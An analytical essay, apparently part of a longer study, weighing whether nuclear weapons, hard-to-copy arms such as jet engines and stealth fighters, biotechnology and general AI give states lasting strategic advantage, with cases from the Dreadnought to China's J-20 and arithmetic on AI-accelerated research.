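Nuclear weapons do not make a country richer, as a leading sector does, but Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, argued in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989) that they had changed what a war between great powers could achieve. In earlier wars, an army usually had to defeat the enemy's forces before it could destroy the enemy's cities. With nuclear missiles, the losing side can still destroy the winner's cities, so victory no longer protects them.

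The argument depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. If a state has 200 warheads and a surprise attack destroys 95 percent of them, ten remain. If half of those get through, the attacker loses five cities. No attacker can be sure of destroying even 95 percent, because states keep missiles in submarines, on mobile launchers and in buried concrete silos. Once both sides can retaliate, a larger arsenal adds little to either side's safety. Jervis inferred that the superpowers would stay at peace, that crises between them would be rare, and that political outcomes would depend little on who had more weapons. The international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz further concluded that a modest arsenal lets a weak state deter a strong one.

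The Cold War supports much of this view. By most estimates, the Soviet economy at its peak was little more than half the size of the American one, and the Soviet Union fell far behind in computing. Yet the United States could never turn its lead into safety from Soviet attack, as it should have been able to if broad technologies decided everything. A state also does not need a civilian nuclear industry to get the protection of nuclear weapons. Almost every analyst believes Israel has them, and it has no nuclear power station.

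But the bomb is better described as having few uses than as being hard to copy. The Soviet Union tested one four years after the United States did, and nine states now have them, including North Korea, one of the world's poorest countries. A nuclear arsenal mostly protects its owner. It did not help the United States win in Vietnam or the Soviet Union win in Afghanistan, and it did not stop India and Pakistan from fighting a limited war in 1999, a year after both had tested weapons. Trade, alliances and the memory of two world wars may also help explain why the great powers have not gone to war with each other since 1945.

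Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020), doubt that second-strike capability is as secure as Jervis assumed. They note that the superpowers kept spending on accurate missiles and on ways to find each other's submarines, which makes sense only if governments thought an arsenal could become vulnerable. Some analysts now expect AI to help find submarines. If Lieber and Press are right, a state has to keep renewing its ability to retaliate, which requires equipment much harder to make than a simple bomb.

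Quiet submarines are an example of a hard-to-copy technology. A spy ring run by John Walker, an American naval officer, told the Soviet Union how the United States Navy made its quiet propellers. But making them took computer-controlled milling machines more accurate than any the Soviet Union could build, so the information was of little use by itself.

### Why weapons became harder to copy

Gilli and Gilli use the propellers to challenge an assumption that Gilpin and Waltz shared. Waltz thought competition would make the great powers' weapons much alike, and Gilpin saw a historical tendency for the dominant state's military techniques to spread. If they were right, no state could keep a lead in weapons for long. Gilli and Gilli reply that copying was easy in 1906 but has since become very difficult.

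In their account, an imitator can copy a foreign design cheaply only if it has laboratories, factories and skilled people good enough to use the design, which they call absorptive capacity, and if it can obtain the knowledge behind it. Growing complexity has made both conditions harder to meet. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s. Going from 300 parts to 300,000 raises the number of possible pairs from about 45,000 to about 45 billion. In most pairs the parts never affect each other, but engineers have to find the pairs in which they do.

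General industrial skill used to be enough to make advanced military equipment. Rolls-Royce, then a carmaker, delivered a reliable aircraft engine within a year of starting to produce them in the First World War. Military work has since become more specialised, and can require precision that even an excellent car factory has no reason to achieve. Stealth aircraft have shapes and coatings that weaken their radar echo, but they lose much of this concealment if the heads of three screws stick out from the skin, even by less than an eighth of an inch.

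Gilli and Gilli test the argument on two rising powers that tried to copy a rival's best weapon. Germany imitated the British battleship *Dreadnought*, which carried only big guns and made earlier battleships obsolete. China tried to match the American F-22 stealth fighter.

| | Germany and the *Dreadnought* | China and the F-22 |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's weapon entered service | 1906 | 2005 |
| Imitator's experience at the start | Little more than a decade of building warships | Soviet fighter designs of the 1950s and 1960s |
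| Access to foreign secrets | Limited, and partly ignored | About 50 terabytes of stolen data and a crashed F-117 stealth aircraft |
| Military spending over the period | Doubled | Rose about tenfold |
| Result | Comparable ships in three to five years | An inferior aircraft after about twenty years |

Germany succeeded despite its navy, which disregarded early reports about the *Dreadnought* and obstructed work on turbines. By 1910 or 1911, German companies were making modern turbines without foreign partners. Krupp's six-inch armour gave about as much protection as eight inches of the British equivalent. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45 percent of British shells and 2.3 percent of German shells hit their targets.

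China had much more help, including the stolen data, a Russian licence to build the Su-27 fighter, and joint ventures with Western aerospace companies. It still struggled with older aircraft. At one point the Chinese engines in its version of the Su-27 reportedly needed an overhaul every thirty hours of flight, compared with every four hundred hours for the Russian original. Copying did not save much money either. Gilli and Gilli cite estimates of $100 million to $120 million for China's J-20 stealth fighter and $143 million for the F-22. They put the saving at 14 to 20 percent, though those prices imply 16 to 30 percent.

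The difference in speed, however, may owe as much to general development as to the complexity of the weapon. Germany in 1906 was already one of the world's leading industrial countries, with excellent steelmakers and chemists, whereas China in the 1990s was poor.

Cases from rich countries are more convincing because they remove that difference. Japan, at the height of its success in electronics, developed the F-2 fighter from the American F-16 with American help. The F-2 was no better than the F-16C and cost at least twice as much. This is also a problem for leading-sector theory, since Japan's dominance in new industries did not produce a competitive weapon. In 2017 the United States Air Force estimated that restarting production of the F-22, which had stopped in 2011, would cost $10 billion, a quarter of the procurement cost of 194 aircraft. The United States had similar trouble with Fogbank,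 a material in its nuclear warheads. It had kept few records of how to make the material, most of the experts had left, and replacing it took ten years and more than $90 million.

The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) objects that governments would not need export controls if complexity alone kept rivals out. It adds that Gilli and Gilli say little about the arms trade, through which even great powers acquire advanced equipment. The later history of the Soviet propellers supports the objection. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway broke Western export rules by selling the Soviet Union milling machines and controls suitable for making propellers. American officials blamed the sale for quieter Soviet submarines, though Soviet designs had begun to improve earlier. A hard-to-copy weapon may therefore depend on a few machines that a rival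 can buy, in which case the lead lasts only as long as allies refuse to sell them.

### What it takes to build a fighter engine

The military jet engine is the best example of a technology that is hard to copy. Its compressor squeezes incoming air, fuel burns in that air, and the hot gas spins a turbine that drives the compressor. The gas then leaves the back of the engine, producing thrust. In the turbofans that power modern fighters, the turbine also drives a large fan that pushes extra air around the core. An engine of a given size produces more thrust when the gas is hotter, so designers raise the temperature as high as the metal can withstand.

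In a modern fighter engine, the gas reaches the turbine at more than 1,600 °C, although the nickel alloys of the blades melt at roughly 1,300 to 1,400 °C. The blades survive because cooler air from the compressor flows through narrow channels inside them and out through tiny holes, forming a protective film. A ceramic coating keeps out more of the heat.

Each blade also spins fast enough to put several tonnes of pull on its root. Ordinary metal consists of many small crystals, which slowly slide past one another under heat and load until the blade stretches. Foundries avoid this by growing each blade as a single crystal. They draw the mould slowly out of the furnace so the metal hardens from one end, and a narrow spiral at the base lets only one crystal grow through. Workers then dissolve a ceramic core inside the blade, which leaves the cooling channels. If a second crystal forms or the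 core shifts slightly during casting, they have to scrap the blade.

A spy can steal the alloy's composition and the blade's drawings, but it is harder to steal what the foundry learned from thousands of spoiled castings, such as how fast to draw the mould and which small flaws to tolerate. Gilli and Gilli call such knowledge tacit, because the people who have it cannot fully write it down. They quote Ashton Carter, a former American defence secretary, and his co-authors: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen". The knowledge is also spread across a large workforce. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, the newest American stealth fighter, so a single defector could reveal only a small part of what they knew.

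Even with good blades, engineers still have to make the engine work, and make it work inside an aircraft. A variation of a tenth of a millimetre in the gap between a rotating part and its surroundings can upset the system. The intake has to supply the right flow of air even in hard turns. Chinese engineers had to modify the intakes when they fitted the WS-15 engine to the J-20A, the latest single-seat J-20, according to TWZ's *Our Best Look Yet At China’s J-20A Fighter With WS-15 Engines*. The engine also has to supply electricity and cooling for the aircraft's sensors, so a change to the radar may create new work for the engine designers.

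Testing takes longest because the engine must almost never fail. The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) notes that a 0.1 percent probability of failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter such as the F-35. If that were the chance on each flight, an air force flying a hundred sorties a day would lose an engine about every ten days. Engineers therefore run engines for thousands of hours, take them apart, fix whatever has worn or cracked, and start again. Computer models shorten this work without replacing it. During development of the American F/A-18, the models failed to predict one problem and were little help in solving it, so the main contractor had to test extensively on the ground and in flight.

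### China's engines and stealth aircraft in 2026

The WS-15 shows how long this can take. China began developing it in the 1990s and spent about $22 billion on engines for its combat aircraft between 2010 and 2015. One of the new engines exploded in a ground test in 2015. A J-20 reportedly flew with one WS-15 in 2022, and another with two in 2023. Army Recognition's *China's J-20A stealth fighter finally flies with WS-15 engines* describes pictures the manufacturer released in January 2026 of a J-20A in the yellow primer typical of production aircraft, apparently flying with the engine.

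J-20As from an operational brigade still had the older WS-10 series engines when they rehearsed for the Zhuhai air show on 4 December 2026. Newdick (2026), in *China's Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut*, suggests that the newer WS-15 may still have problems, or that the air force may find later versions of the WS-10 good enough. Nobody outside China knows how many aircraft have the WS-15.

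Even so, China has made substantial progress. At the same air show in 2018, three of the four J-20s that performed had Russian engines. TWZ reports that by 2024 all of China's main front-line combat types used Chinese-designed engines. WS-15 prototypes reportedly produced at least 36,000 pounds of thrust, compared with about 35,000 for each of the F-22's engines. Durability seems to be the larger remaining gap. 19FortyFive's *Not So Mighty Dragon* says that Chinese engines may last only a quarter as long as Western ones, though this is a rough estimate.

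China has meanwhile built many aircraft. Firstpost's *More 5th-generation fighter jets with China, more combat-hardened pilots in Russia* cites Justin Bronk, an airpower analyst at the Royal United Services Institute in London, who estimates that China had about 50 J-20s in 2020 and at least 320 by late 2025. By his estimate, annual production rose from about 20 to 120. The United States bought fewer than 200 F-22s, although it also has hundreds of F-35s.

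The Pentagon's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025) judged that China's engine development would "likely be gradual". It also recorded the debut of a second Chinese stealth fighter, the J-35A, and of two tailless stealth aircraft. FlightGlobal says the Pentagon thinks the tailless aircraft could become operational by 2035. Missiles are another demanding branch of aerospace, and the Pentagon rates many Chinese models as comparable to the best in the world. It describes China's arsenal of hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, as the world's leading one.

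Gilli and Gilli claimed that China could not catch up at a fraction of the usual time and cost, not that it was bound to fail. China's nearly thirty years of work on one engine support that claim. But a country that imitates slowly can still become dangerous. The difficulty of building engines gave the United States a clear advantage for two decades, and China has reduced the value of that advantage by building large numbers of aircraft that are probably somewhat worse. How much worse is uncertain because the two countries' stealth fighters have never fought each other.

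### How broad aerospace is

Jet engines and stealth coatings have few uses, and Ding and Dafoe list stealth fighters and aircraft engines as assets whose value depends on high barriers to entry. Satellites have more uses. A navigation satellite broadcasts the time from an atomic clock, and a receiver can work out its position by comparing signals from at least four satellites. Soldiers, ships and guided bombs use the same signals as delivery drivers, and banks and telephone networks use them to keep time. In the 1991 war against Iraq, American-led troops used the Global Positioning System to cross desert with few landmarks.

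Satellites therefore also follow the infrastructure logic. Like radar in 1939, they improve forces that did not build them. Unlike a lead in fighters, which strengthens an air force, a lead in satellites also helps the army find its targets and the navy talk to its ships.

Bekar and colleagues distinguish a technology's range from its variety. Satellites have enormous range but only moderate variety, because nearly all their uses involve fixing positions and times, relaying messages or observing the Earth. Aerospace as a whole is therefore broader than nuclear weapons but much narrower than computing, which people put to new uses every year.

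Rivals can also copy some of it. Russia, China and the European Union have each built their own navigation satellites, and China completed its worldwide system in 2020. Launching satellites cheaply has proved harder to copy. SpaceX, an American company, first landed the booster of an orbital rocket in 2015, and no foreign competitor had done so ten years later.

### The computers inside

One objection to this view is that these narrow systems themselves rely heavily on broad technologies. The F-4, an American fighter of 1958, had about 1,000 lines of software, while the F-22 had 1.7 million and the F-35 had 5.6 million. Engineers used computers to design the shape of the F-117, and without software to make constant tiny corrections it "could not even taxi straight". Gilli and Gilli themselves blame software for most of the delays and problems in advanced weapons. A country with excellent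 metalworkers but weak computing could not build such an aircraft.

The Soviet Union's later years fit both accounts. Gilli and Gilli attribute its failure to keep up with American weapons to the complexity of those weapons, but it also fell behind in computers in the same years, and nobody has separated the two causes.

Japan had excellent electronics but still produced a poor fighter. China now has one of the world's largest computing industries, but it has taken decades to make a fighter engine. Strength in computing seems to decide which countries can compete at all, and among those, the countries with long experience of the particular weapon lead.

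AI could make these technologies either harder or easier to copy. Gilli and Gilli expect weapons to become more complex, and so harder to copy, as they become more autonomous. They also wrote in 2019 that machine learning could complement human creativity and intuition but not replace them. That claim looks less certain now that AI models write software and prove theorems. If such models could supply the judgement that veteran engine designers have built up through experience, a latecomer would need fewer veterans. It would still need furnaces, test stands and the time to run engines until they fail.

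## The view that biotechnology matters as much as AI

Advocates of biotechnology expect it to have as broad a range of uses as electricity. They also expect that a country that falls behind will find it at least as hard to catch up as it would in jet engines. By biotechnology they mean altering living things, or building parts of them, to make something useful. The best-known version of the argument is *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (2025), by the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), a body of legislators, executives and former officials that the US Congress set up in 2021. *Biopower* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, makes a similar case and compares biotechnology directly with AI, since either could improve many major industries at once.

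### A field of design

NSCEB starts from the observation that biology is becoming "a field of design". For two centuries biologists mostly studied what nature had made, but they can now write DNA as well as read it. A laboratory can print strands of DNA to order and use a tool such as CRISPR to cut a cell's DNA at a chosen place and change the instructions there. One company uses engineered yeast to turn sugar into thebaine, the raw material for a drug that reverses opioid overdoses. The yeast makes thebaine in months, whereas the poppies that otherwise supply it take years to grow.

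The commission compares this change to chemistry in the 1880s, when chemical engineering led to plastics and synthetic fibres, and to physics in the 1940s, which led to semiconductors and the atomic bomb. The second comparison leaves open whether biology will produce a technology with very broad uses, like semiconductors, or a weapon with hardly any other use, like the bomb.

The commission also argues that biotechnology could both help and harm every strategic sector. Farmers already use it to improve more than 90 percent of American soybeans, corn and cotton, and an enemy could modify a plant disease to attack those crops.

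Its most alarming claim is that the United States has about three years to act and might never recover a lost lead. If China reaches the decisive breakthrough first, the commission warns, "no matter how fast we run, we will never catch up". But the commission's own examples suggest that a country can recover a lost lead. It says that the United States fell behind in military aviation before the First World War but had enormous airpower by the Second, and that the country all but lost the ability to make leading-edge chips but became a global hub for them again after 2022. It also says that important biotechnologies and their supply chains are unusually spread out around the world, which should make a permanent monopoly harder to build.

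The economic forecasts also need care. CNAS cites a McKinsey estimate that biotechnology could have a direct effect of up to $4 trillion a year, but gives the period as the next 20 years in one place and as 2030 to 2040 in another. Both CNAS and NSCEB use a figure of nearly $30 trillion. NSCEB uses it for the value of the manufacturing industries that will use biological methods extensively. CNAS says those methods could "account for" that output, which is a much larger claim, because an industry can use a method extensively without owing all its output to it.

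### Dependence on Chinese companies

The commission's most concrete evidence is a 2024 survey in which 79 percent of American biopharmaceutical companies depended on Chinese contractors for at least some of their manufacturing. The best known of these contractors is WuXi AppTec, which develops and makes drugs for other firms.

The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American trade group with about 1,200 members, ran the survey among its own members. According to Fierce Pharma, an industry news site that obtained the results, 134 people at 124 companies answered, most of them at firms with fewer than 250 employees. The 79 percent are the respondents who said a Chinese contractor supported at least one of their contracts or products. That support could range from testing an early compound for toxicity to making an approved medicine.

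The survey therefore cannot show what share of American medicines would run short if China stopped supplying them. BIO also had an interest in the result, since it was then warning Congress against a sudden break with Chinese suppliers. Later accounts have overstated the finding. NSCEB calls the American industry "utterly reliant" on WuXi AppTec, although the 79 percent covers all Chinese contractors. *Understanding the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Report*, from the think tank CSIS, applies the figure to American pharmaceutical companies in general.

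Still, some dependence is common. In a separate survey, reported in BioCentury's *Anti-China bills portend massive blow to biotech*, 106 of 141 respondents worked with Chinese contractors or genomics companies. BIO's figures on how long switching takes are more useful for judging China's leverage. About half of BIO's respondents said that moving production of a medicine already on sale could take two to eight years. A supply cut-off could do harm for much of that time, although regulators would probably approve new factories faster in an emergency. Ding and Dafoe illustrated the same logic of dependency with nitrates.

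Some of the evidence for this view concerns chemistry more than biotechnology. NSCEB says that the United States imports up to 90 percent of some common medicines, such as ibuprofen and acetaminophen, from China, though elsewhere it gives 70 percent for acetaminophen. Factories make these drugs by traditional chemical processes, so a country that leads in gene editing could still run out of them. The commission hopes that biological methods could eventually produce up to half of the drugs on the official US list of essential medicines, but it accepts that biotechnology alone cannot fix the supply problem.

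China depends on the United States too. Groenewegen Lau (2025) told a congressional commission on China that China made up only about 4.8 percent of the world biotechnology market in 2024, while the United States made up 35 percent. China's home market is too small to pay for the most expensive new treatments, so its firms need foreign customers and investors. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, warns that cutting these ties would slow innovation on all sides.

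Whether China or the United States leads in biotechnology depends on the measure. By NSCEB's figures, Chinese researchers wrote 60 percent of the most-cited papers in synthetic biology in 2023, up from 13 percent in 2010, while the American share fell from 45 percent to 7. But Ding's work on Germany's chemists is a reason not to infer economic leadership from scientific leadership. Pharma Manufacturing's *US biotech leadership at risk as China dominates manufacturing* (2026) describes a survey of 117 Americans in senior positions in industry and universities. They put China decisively ahead in two of six areas, clinical development and supply chains.

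### What Congress has enacted

Congress has acted on part of the commission's advice. President Trump signed the BIOSECURE Act on 18 December 2025 as a section of the annual defence act. Baker McKenzie's *The BIOSECURE Act becomes law* (2026) explains that federal agencies may not contract with a company that uses equipment or services from a "biotechnology company of concern" to carry out the contract. Earlier drafts named five Chinese firms, but according to Sidley's *BIOSECURE Act Included in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025), the final text names none. It covers firms on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, and officials can add others that meet set criteria.

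WuXi AppTec's case shows how uncertain this is in practice. The Pentagon put the company on its list of Chinese military companies on 8 June 2026, and the company called the decision baseless (Serebrov, *Wuxi Apptec insists it's 'not a Chinese military company'*). According to a Chinese state newspaper, a court ruled for the company in August, and the Pentagon took it off the list in November but kept the right to put it back (Zhang, 2026, *WuXi AppTec removed from US military company list after court order*).

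The defence act also requires the Pentagon to open a Biotechnology Management Office and to support commercial-scale manufacturing plants. Goodwin's *Final FY 2026 NDAA Includes BIOSECURE* (2025) traces the act's military biotechnology provisions to the commission's report. The office has to rely on existing research money, according to McGuireWoods Consulting's *BIOSECURE Act Included in the National Defense Authorization Act*. BioCentury's *Defense bill's China, biotech research provisions likely to have limited impact* (2025) predicted that neither the restrictions nor the research measures would have much effect. The commission counted 26 provisions at least partly reflecting its recommendations that had become law by June 2026 (NSCEB, 2026). A bill to give researchers a single point of access to biological data was still before Congress.

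A 2025 law on outbound investment may go further. In October 2026 the Treasury proposed rules under it that would limit American investment in Chinese biotechnology. The Select Committee on the CCP welcomed the proposal in *New Biotech Investment Rules Help Stop CCP Takeover of Medicine Supply Chains* (2026). Tang (2026) notes in *US bans imports from 3 Chinese biotech companies over forced labor allegations* that the same proposal covers AI and supercomputing. American officials therefore already put biotechnology beside AI on some lists. This shows what worries them, but such worries can be misplaced, as the lists of the 1980s showed.

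### Fuel, blood and soldiers

Most of the military uses of biotechnology that NSCEB describes are in supply and medicine. A Pentagon programme has given 34 companies planning grants worth more than $60 million in total to design factories that could use living cells to make products such as rocket propellant, jet fuel and textiles for uniforms. Army researchers are developing bacteria that glow near the chemicals in buried landmines. CNAS also describes runways of "living concrete", in which bacteria fill cracks as they appear, and armour made of engineered spider silk up to three times as tough as Kevlar.

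The commission's chairman, Senator Todd Young, considers biotechnology a separate domain of warfare. In Axios' *U.S. trails China in race to utilize biotech on the battlefield*, he cites blood that medics could make near the front and store without refrigeration, which would save soldiers who now bleed to death before they reach a hospital. He also hopes for biologically made propellants that would extend the range of existing missiles. Axios adds that the United States lacks the factories to make such products and that taking them from laboratory to market is expensive.

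These uses differ in how much they would change a war. Making jet fuel from microbes instead of oil would keep an enemy from cutting off the supply by sinking tankers, but it would not make a fighter fly better. A propellant with more thrust would improve the weapon itself. Together, many modest gains in supply and medicine would resemble the slow general-purpose military transformation that Ding and Dafoe describe for electricity, but most of the products are still in the laboratory or the pilot plant.

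Human enhancement is the most speculative use. NSCEB warns of Chinese "super-soldiers" with edited genes and brains connected to computers, although it describes brain-computer interfaces as a far-future capability outside its main focus. A person born from an embryo edited in 2026 would not be old enough to enlist until about 2044. Thousands of genetic variants each have a tiny effect on intelligence, so nobody yet knows which edits would make a soldier more intelligent.

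### Why biological weapons are hard to use

Biological weapons could kill more people than any other product of biotechnology, yet states have gained little from them. NSCEB reports that the Soviet Union was producing more than 5,000 tons of anthrax a year by 1987, though that is probably the amount its plants could have made in wartime. The Soviet Union had not used any of its anthrax by the time it collapsed in 1991.

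Biological weapons act too slowly to stop an advancing tank column, because most infections take days to make people ill. Wind may carry the germs away from the target, and sunlight kills many of them. Diseases that spread from person to person may also infect the attacker's side. When Japanese forces spread cholera and other diseases in eastern China in 1942, more than 10,000 of their own soldiers fell ill, by one account. Anthrax rarely spreads between people, but its spores last for decades in soil. Britain tested it on the Scottish island of Gruinard during the Second World War and did not declare the island safe until 1990.

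Biological weapons are also poor deterrents. A nuclear power tests and parades its missiles so that rivals know it can retaliate. A 1972 treaty bans biological weapons, so a state that makes them has to hide them, and a secret weapon does not deter anyone. The United States gave up its biological weapons programme in 1969, when it already had a large nuclear arsenal.

Engineering might remove some of these obstacles. A government could secretly vaccinate its troops before releasing a disease or, as NSCEB fears, use an untraceable pathogen. Speed would also matter less in sabotage than in battle.

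The reasons for a state's restraint hardly apply to terrorists and lone attackers. They have no territory to protect and often no population that an enemy could punish, and even an attack that works badly may cause panic. Lack of skill has mostly stopped them. Aum Shinrikyo, a rich Japanese cult with trained scientists, sprayed anthrax from a Tokyo rooftop in 1993, but it had grown a vaccine strain and apparently killed nobody. Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory. Cheaper DNA synthesis and advice from AI might reduce the skill required, and researchers have begun to test this with novices in the laboratory.

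A pandemic started by such a group would be a catastrophe for every country. In Ding and Dafoe's formula, preventing one scores very high on importance but low on "nationalization", because no great power could count on gaining from the disaster. Defence against pandemics is partly an exception, because a country that can identify a virus and make a vaccine first would reopen its economy sooner and could choose which other countries to help. CNAS asks readers to imagine the United States waiting months longer than its competitors for a vaccine, or having to buy one from China.

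### How biotechnology meets the three criteria

Biotechnology clearly meets Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's test of complementarity, because later inventors keep building on its tools. In the 1970s, American scientists learned to join DNA from different organisms, which led to synthetic insulin and new crops.

The evidence on pervasiveness is mixed. Many industries could use engineered cells, but CNAS says that investment still goes overwhelmingly to health and medicine. CNAS also cites an estimate that the "bioeconomy" made up more than 5 percent of American GDP in 2016. That figure is hard to interpret because CNAS defines the term to include products of biological resources that involve no biotechnology, which would include wooden chairs.

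Biotechnology has improved rapidly at reading genomes. The first nearly complete human genome took 13 years and $2.7 billion to read, and a machine can now read one in less than a day for under $1,000. But the cost of turning this knowledge into a working product has not fallen nearly as fast. Jack Scannell, a British analyst of the drug industry, and his colleagues calculated in 2012 that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950.

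The later stages are slow partly because testing takes so long. An engineer can test a new program in seconds, but a biologist has to wait for cells to grow, and a crop may need a whole season. Doctors have to follow patients for months or years to find out whether a treatment works and is safe. Scaling up is also hard. Yeast that thrives in a flask may do badly in a 100,000-litre tank, where oxygen and heat spread unevenly. Cells that stop making the product can also outgrow those that still make it, and may take over the tank.

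NSCEB indirectly acknowledges these limits by calling for national research programmes to make biology "predictably engineerable" and scale-up "predictable, rapid, and cost-competitive". It also wants simpler rules for products that regulators already know well, and changes to military specifications that hinder biological substitutes. Those reforms could shorten the delays, though human trials will still take longer than software tests. Biotechnology looks like a good candidate for a general-purpose technology, but it has not yet spread far outside medicine and farming.

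### Whether AI transforms biotechnology or the reverse

To quickly compare how general two technologies are, Ding suggests asking which one transforms the other. In an interview, Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), he says that advances in AI will transform electric vehicles, while advances in electric vehicles do little for AI. For biotechnology, he compares patents instead of applying this test. Inventors who cite machine-learning patents come from a much wider range of fields than those who cite biotechnology patents. He accepts that biotechnology may still prove general-purpose, and agrees that better health could make workers more productive in every industry.

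Applied to biotechnology, the test favours AI. The clearest evidence is AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind that predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules folded into a shape that largely determines what it does in the body. Many drugs work by fitting into a protein. Researchers used to determine protein shapes one at a time, often over months or years. AlphaFold learned from those results, and scientists have since used it and similar tools to predict hundreds of millions more shapes, most of them very accurately.

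Protein design reverses the task of predicting a protein's shape. A researcher chooses a function, such as binding to a virus, and a program proposes a chain of amino acids that should fold into a suitable shape. David Baker, who uses computers to design new proteins, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of the AlphaFold team.

Biotechnology has done much less for AI than AI has done for biotechnology. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) suggests that DNA could one day store data, since an amount the size of a poppy seed could hold everything in the Library of Congress, and that biological parts might replace some semiconductors. But writing data into DNA is still slow and expensive, and the leading AI models run on silicon chips.

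Biotechnology is more than an application of AI, because AI models of biology depend on laboratory work. AlphaFold could not have worked without the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of protein shapes that laboratories had built up over decades. Better models also make good biological data and the laboratories that can check predictions more valuable. Knowing a protein's shape is not enough to predict whether a drug that binds to it will cure a patient, because most proteins do several jobs and the same DNA works differently in hundreds of types of cell.

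The commission would probably call the two technologies complementary. It writes of their "convergence" and expects the countries that master both to gain most. But it credits AI, along with engineering and automation, with turning biology into a field of design, and it does not claim that biology is doing as much for AI. Even so, a lead in AI would not guarantee a lead in biotechnology. If many countries have good AI models, the advantage may go to the one with the best biological data and the most experience of running large fermentation tanks, which the commission fears will be China.

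Ding's test also measures only how general a technology is. Biotechnology can be less general than AI and still give China leverage over the United States, if China is the only supplier of a medicine that Americans need.

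## The view that general intelligence differs in kind from other technologies

AI ranks ahead of biotechnology on Ding's test but still counts as the latest in a series of general-purpose technologies that began with steam. Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, agrees with Ding and Dafoe that AI is emerging as a general-purpose technology, whose effects usually arrive gradually. But he also considers the possibility that AI could be what he calls a revolutionary technology, if it eventually replaces human labour in most kinds of work. The closest historical parallels would then be the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming, and the Industrial Revolution.

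Garfinkel bases the distinction on labour. Electrified factories still needed people to design, wire and repair their motors. Computers took over clerks' arithmetic but created demand for programmers. Each time, people moved to work that the machines could not do, and the supply of skilled people limited how fast the technology spread. A machine that could do nearly all of the remaining work would remove this limit, whereas an AI that could do only half of it would be another general-purpose technology, though a very disruptive one.

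Four arguments support the idea that general AI differs in kind. It might produce other technologies, replace the skilled people that every earlier technology needed, speed up its own development, and act without human direction. Each argument depends on a different premise, so one can accept some and reject others.

### Producing other technologies

The first Industrial Revolution is a partial precedent. Crafts (2021) holds in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology* that its essence was a new method of invention, not rapid growth in the short run. If AI is also a new method of invention, as the IMF thinks likely, a lead in AI could produce leads in materials, sensors and medicines, whereas a lead in jet engines mostly produces better jet engines.

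*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026), a paper from OpenAI, applies this idea to the submarines that carry nuclear missiles. American second-strike capability depends heavily on these submarines staying hidden. In the paper's hypothetical scenario, AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. Ten years at that pace would bring a century of progress, so the sensors of 2040 would be as good as those otherwise expected in 2130.

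The United States Navy plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines. The last should enter service in the early 2040s and retire in the 2080s, so its designers have to guess what sensors it will face sixty years from now. In OpenAI's example, detection science would advance about fifty years past that level before the last submarine's first patrol.

The arithmetic is correct, but the factor of ten is an assumption that Pruet and colleagues offer as an illustration, not a forecast. They point to relevant research. Engineers have long tried to use AI to pick out the faint magnetic trace of a steel hull from background noise. Generative AI has shown promise in the search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which could make very sensitive magnetic detectors practical at sea. When the paper appeared in February 2026, nobody had confirmed a breakthrough.

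Scientists disagree about how much AI will speed up their work. Microsoft's chief executive hopes to use AI to fit 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, quoted by Pruet and colleagues, warn that AI could slow science by making good predictions from wrong theories, so that researchers keep those theories longer. This happened without AI when Ptolemy's Earth-centred model predicted the planets' positions well enough for astronomers to use it for some fourteen centuries.

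The paper's doubt about whether AI can make original discoveries at all looks out of date now that AI models have proved famous open conjectures in mathematics. But mathematicians can check a proof without building anything. This argument's weakest premise is that other research depends on thinking nearly as much as mathematics does.

### How much faster a project can go

Suppose thinking takes 80 percent of the time in a research project and experiments take the other 20 percent. If AI makes the thinking ten times faster, the thinking takes only 8 percent of the project's original time. The experiments still take 20 percent, so the project needs 28 percent of the original time and goes 1/(0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6, times faster. Even if the thinking took no time, the experiments would still take 20 percent, so the project could never go more than five times faster.

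Computer engineers know this rule as Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains from extra processors. If *p* is the share of the work that is thinking and *s* is how many times faster AI makes it, then:

**Overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)**

The table varies the share while keeping the thinking ten times faster. The last column gives the year in which undersea sensing would reach the level otherwise expected in 2084, if the faster pace began in 2030. The last Columbia-class submarine should retire around 2084.

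| Share of the project that is thinking | Overall speed-up | Upper limit, however fast the thinking | Sensors of 2084 arrive in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 percent | 9.2 times | 100 times | 2036 |
| 95 percent | 6.9 times | 20 times | 2038 |
| 80 percent | 3.6 times | 5 times | 2045 |
| 50 percent | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2060 |
| 20 percent | 1.2 times | 1.25 times | 2074 |

For a whole field to go ten times faster, as in OpenAI's example, thinking would have to make up more than 90 percent of the work. Even at 95 percent, AI would have to think nineteen times faster than people do. But submarines last so long that even a modest speed-up would upset the Navy's plans for them. If thinking makes up 80 percent of the work, sensors that would otherwise arrive in 2084 could arrive while the newest submarine still has almost forty years to serve.

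Some military research is almost all thinking. Codebreaking and cipher design are the clearest cases. Pruet and colleagues recall that mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, discovered public-key cryptography with hardly any equipment and kept it secret for years before others published the idea. Finding flaws in software also takes mostly thought, and a programmer can test a new attack on a copy of the target in seconds. Planning the movement of supplies is mostly thought too, but nobody knows how good a plan is until the supplies start moving.

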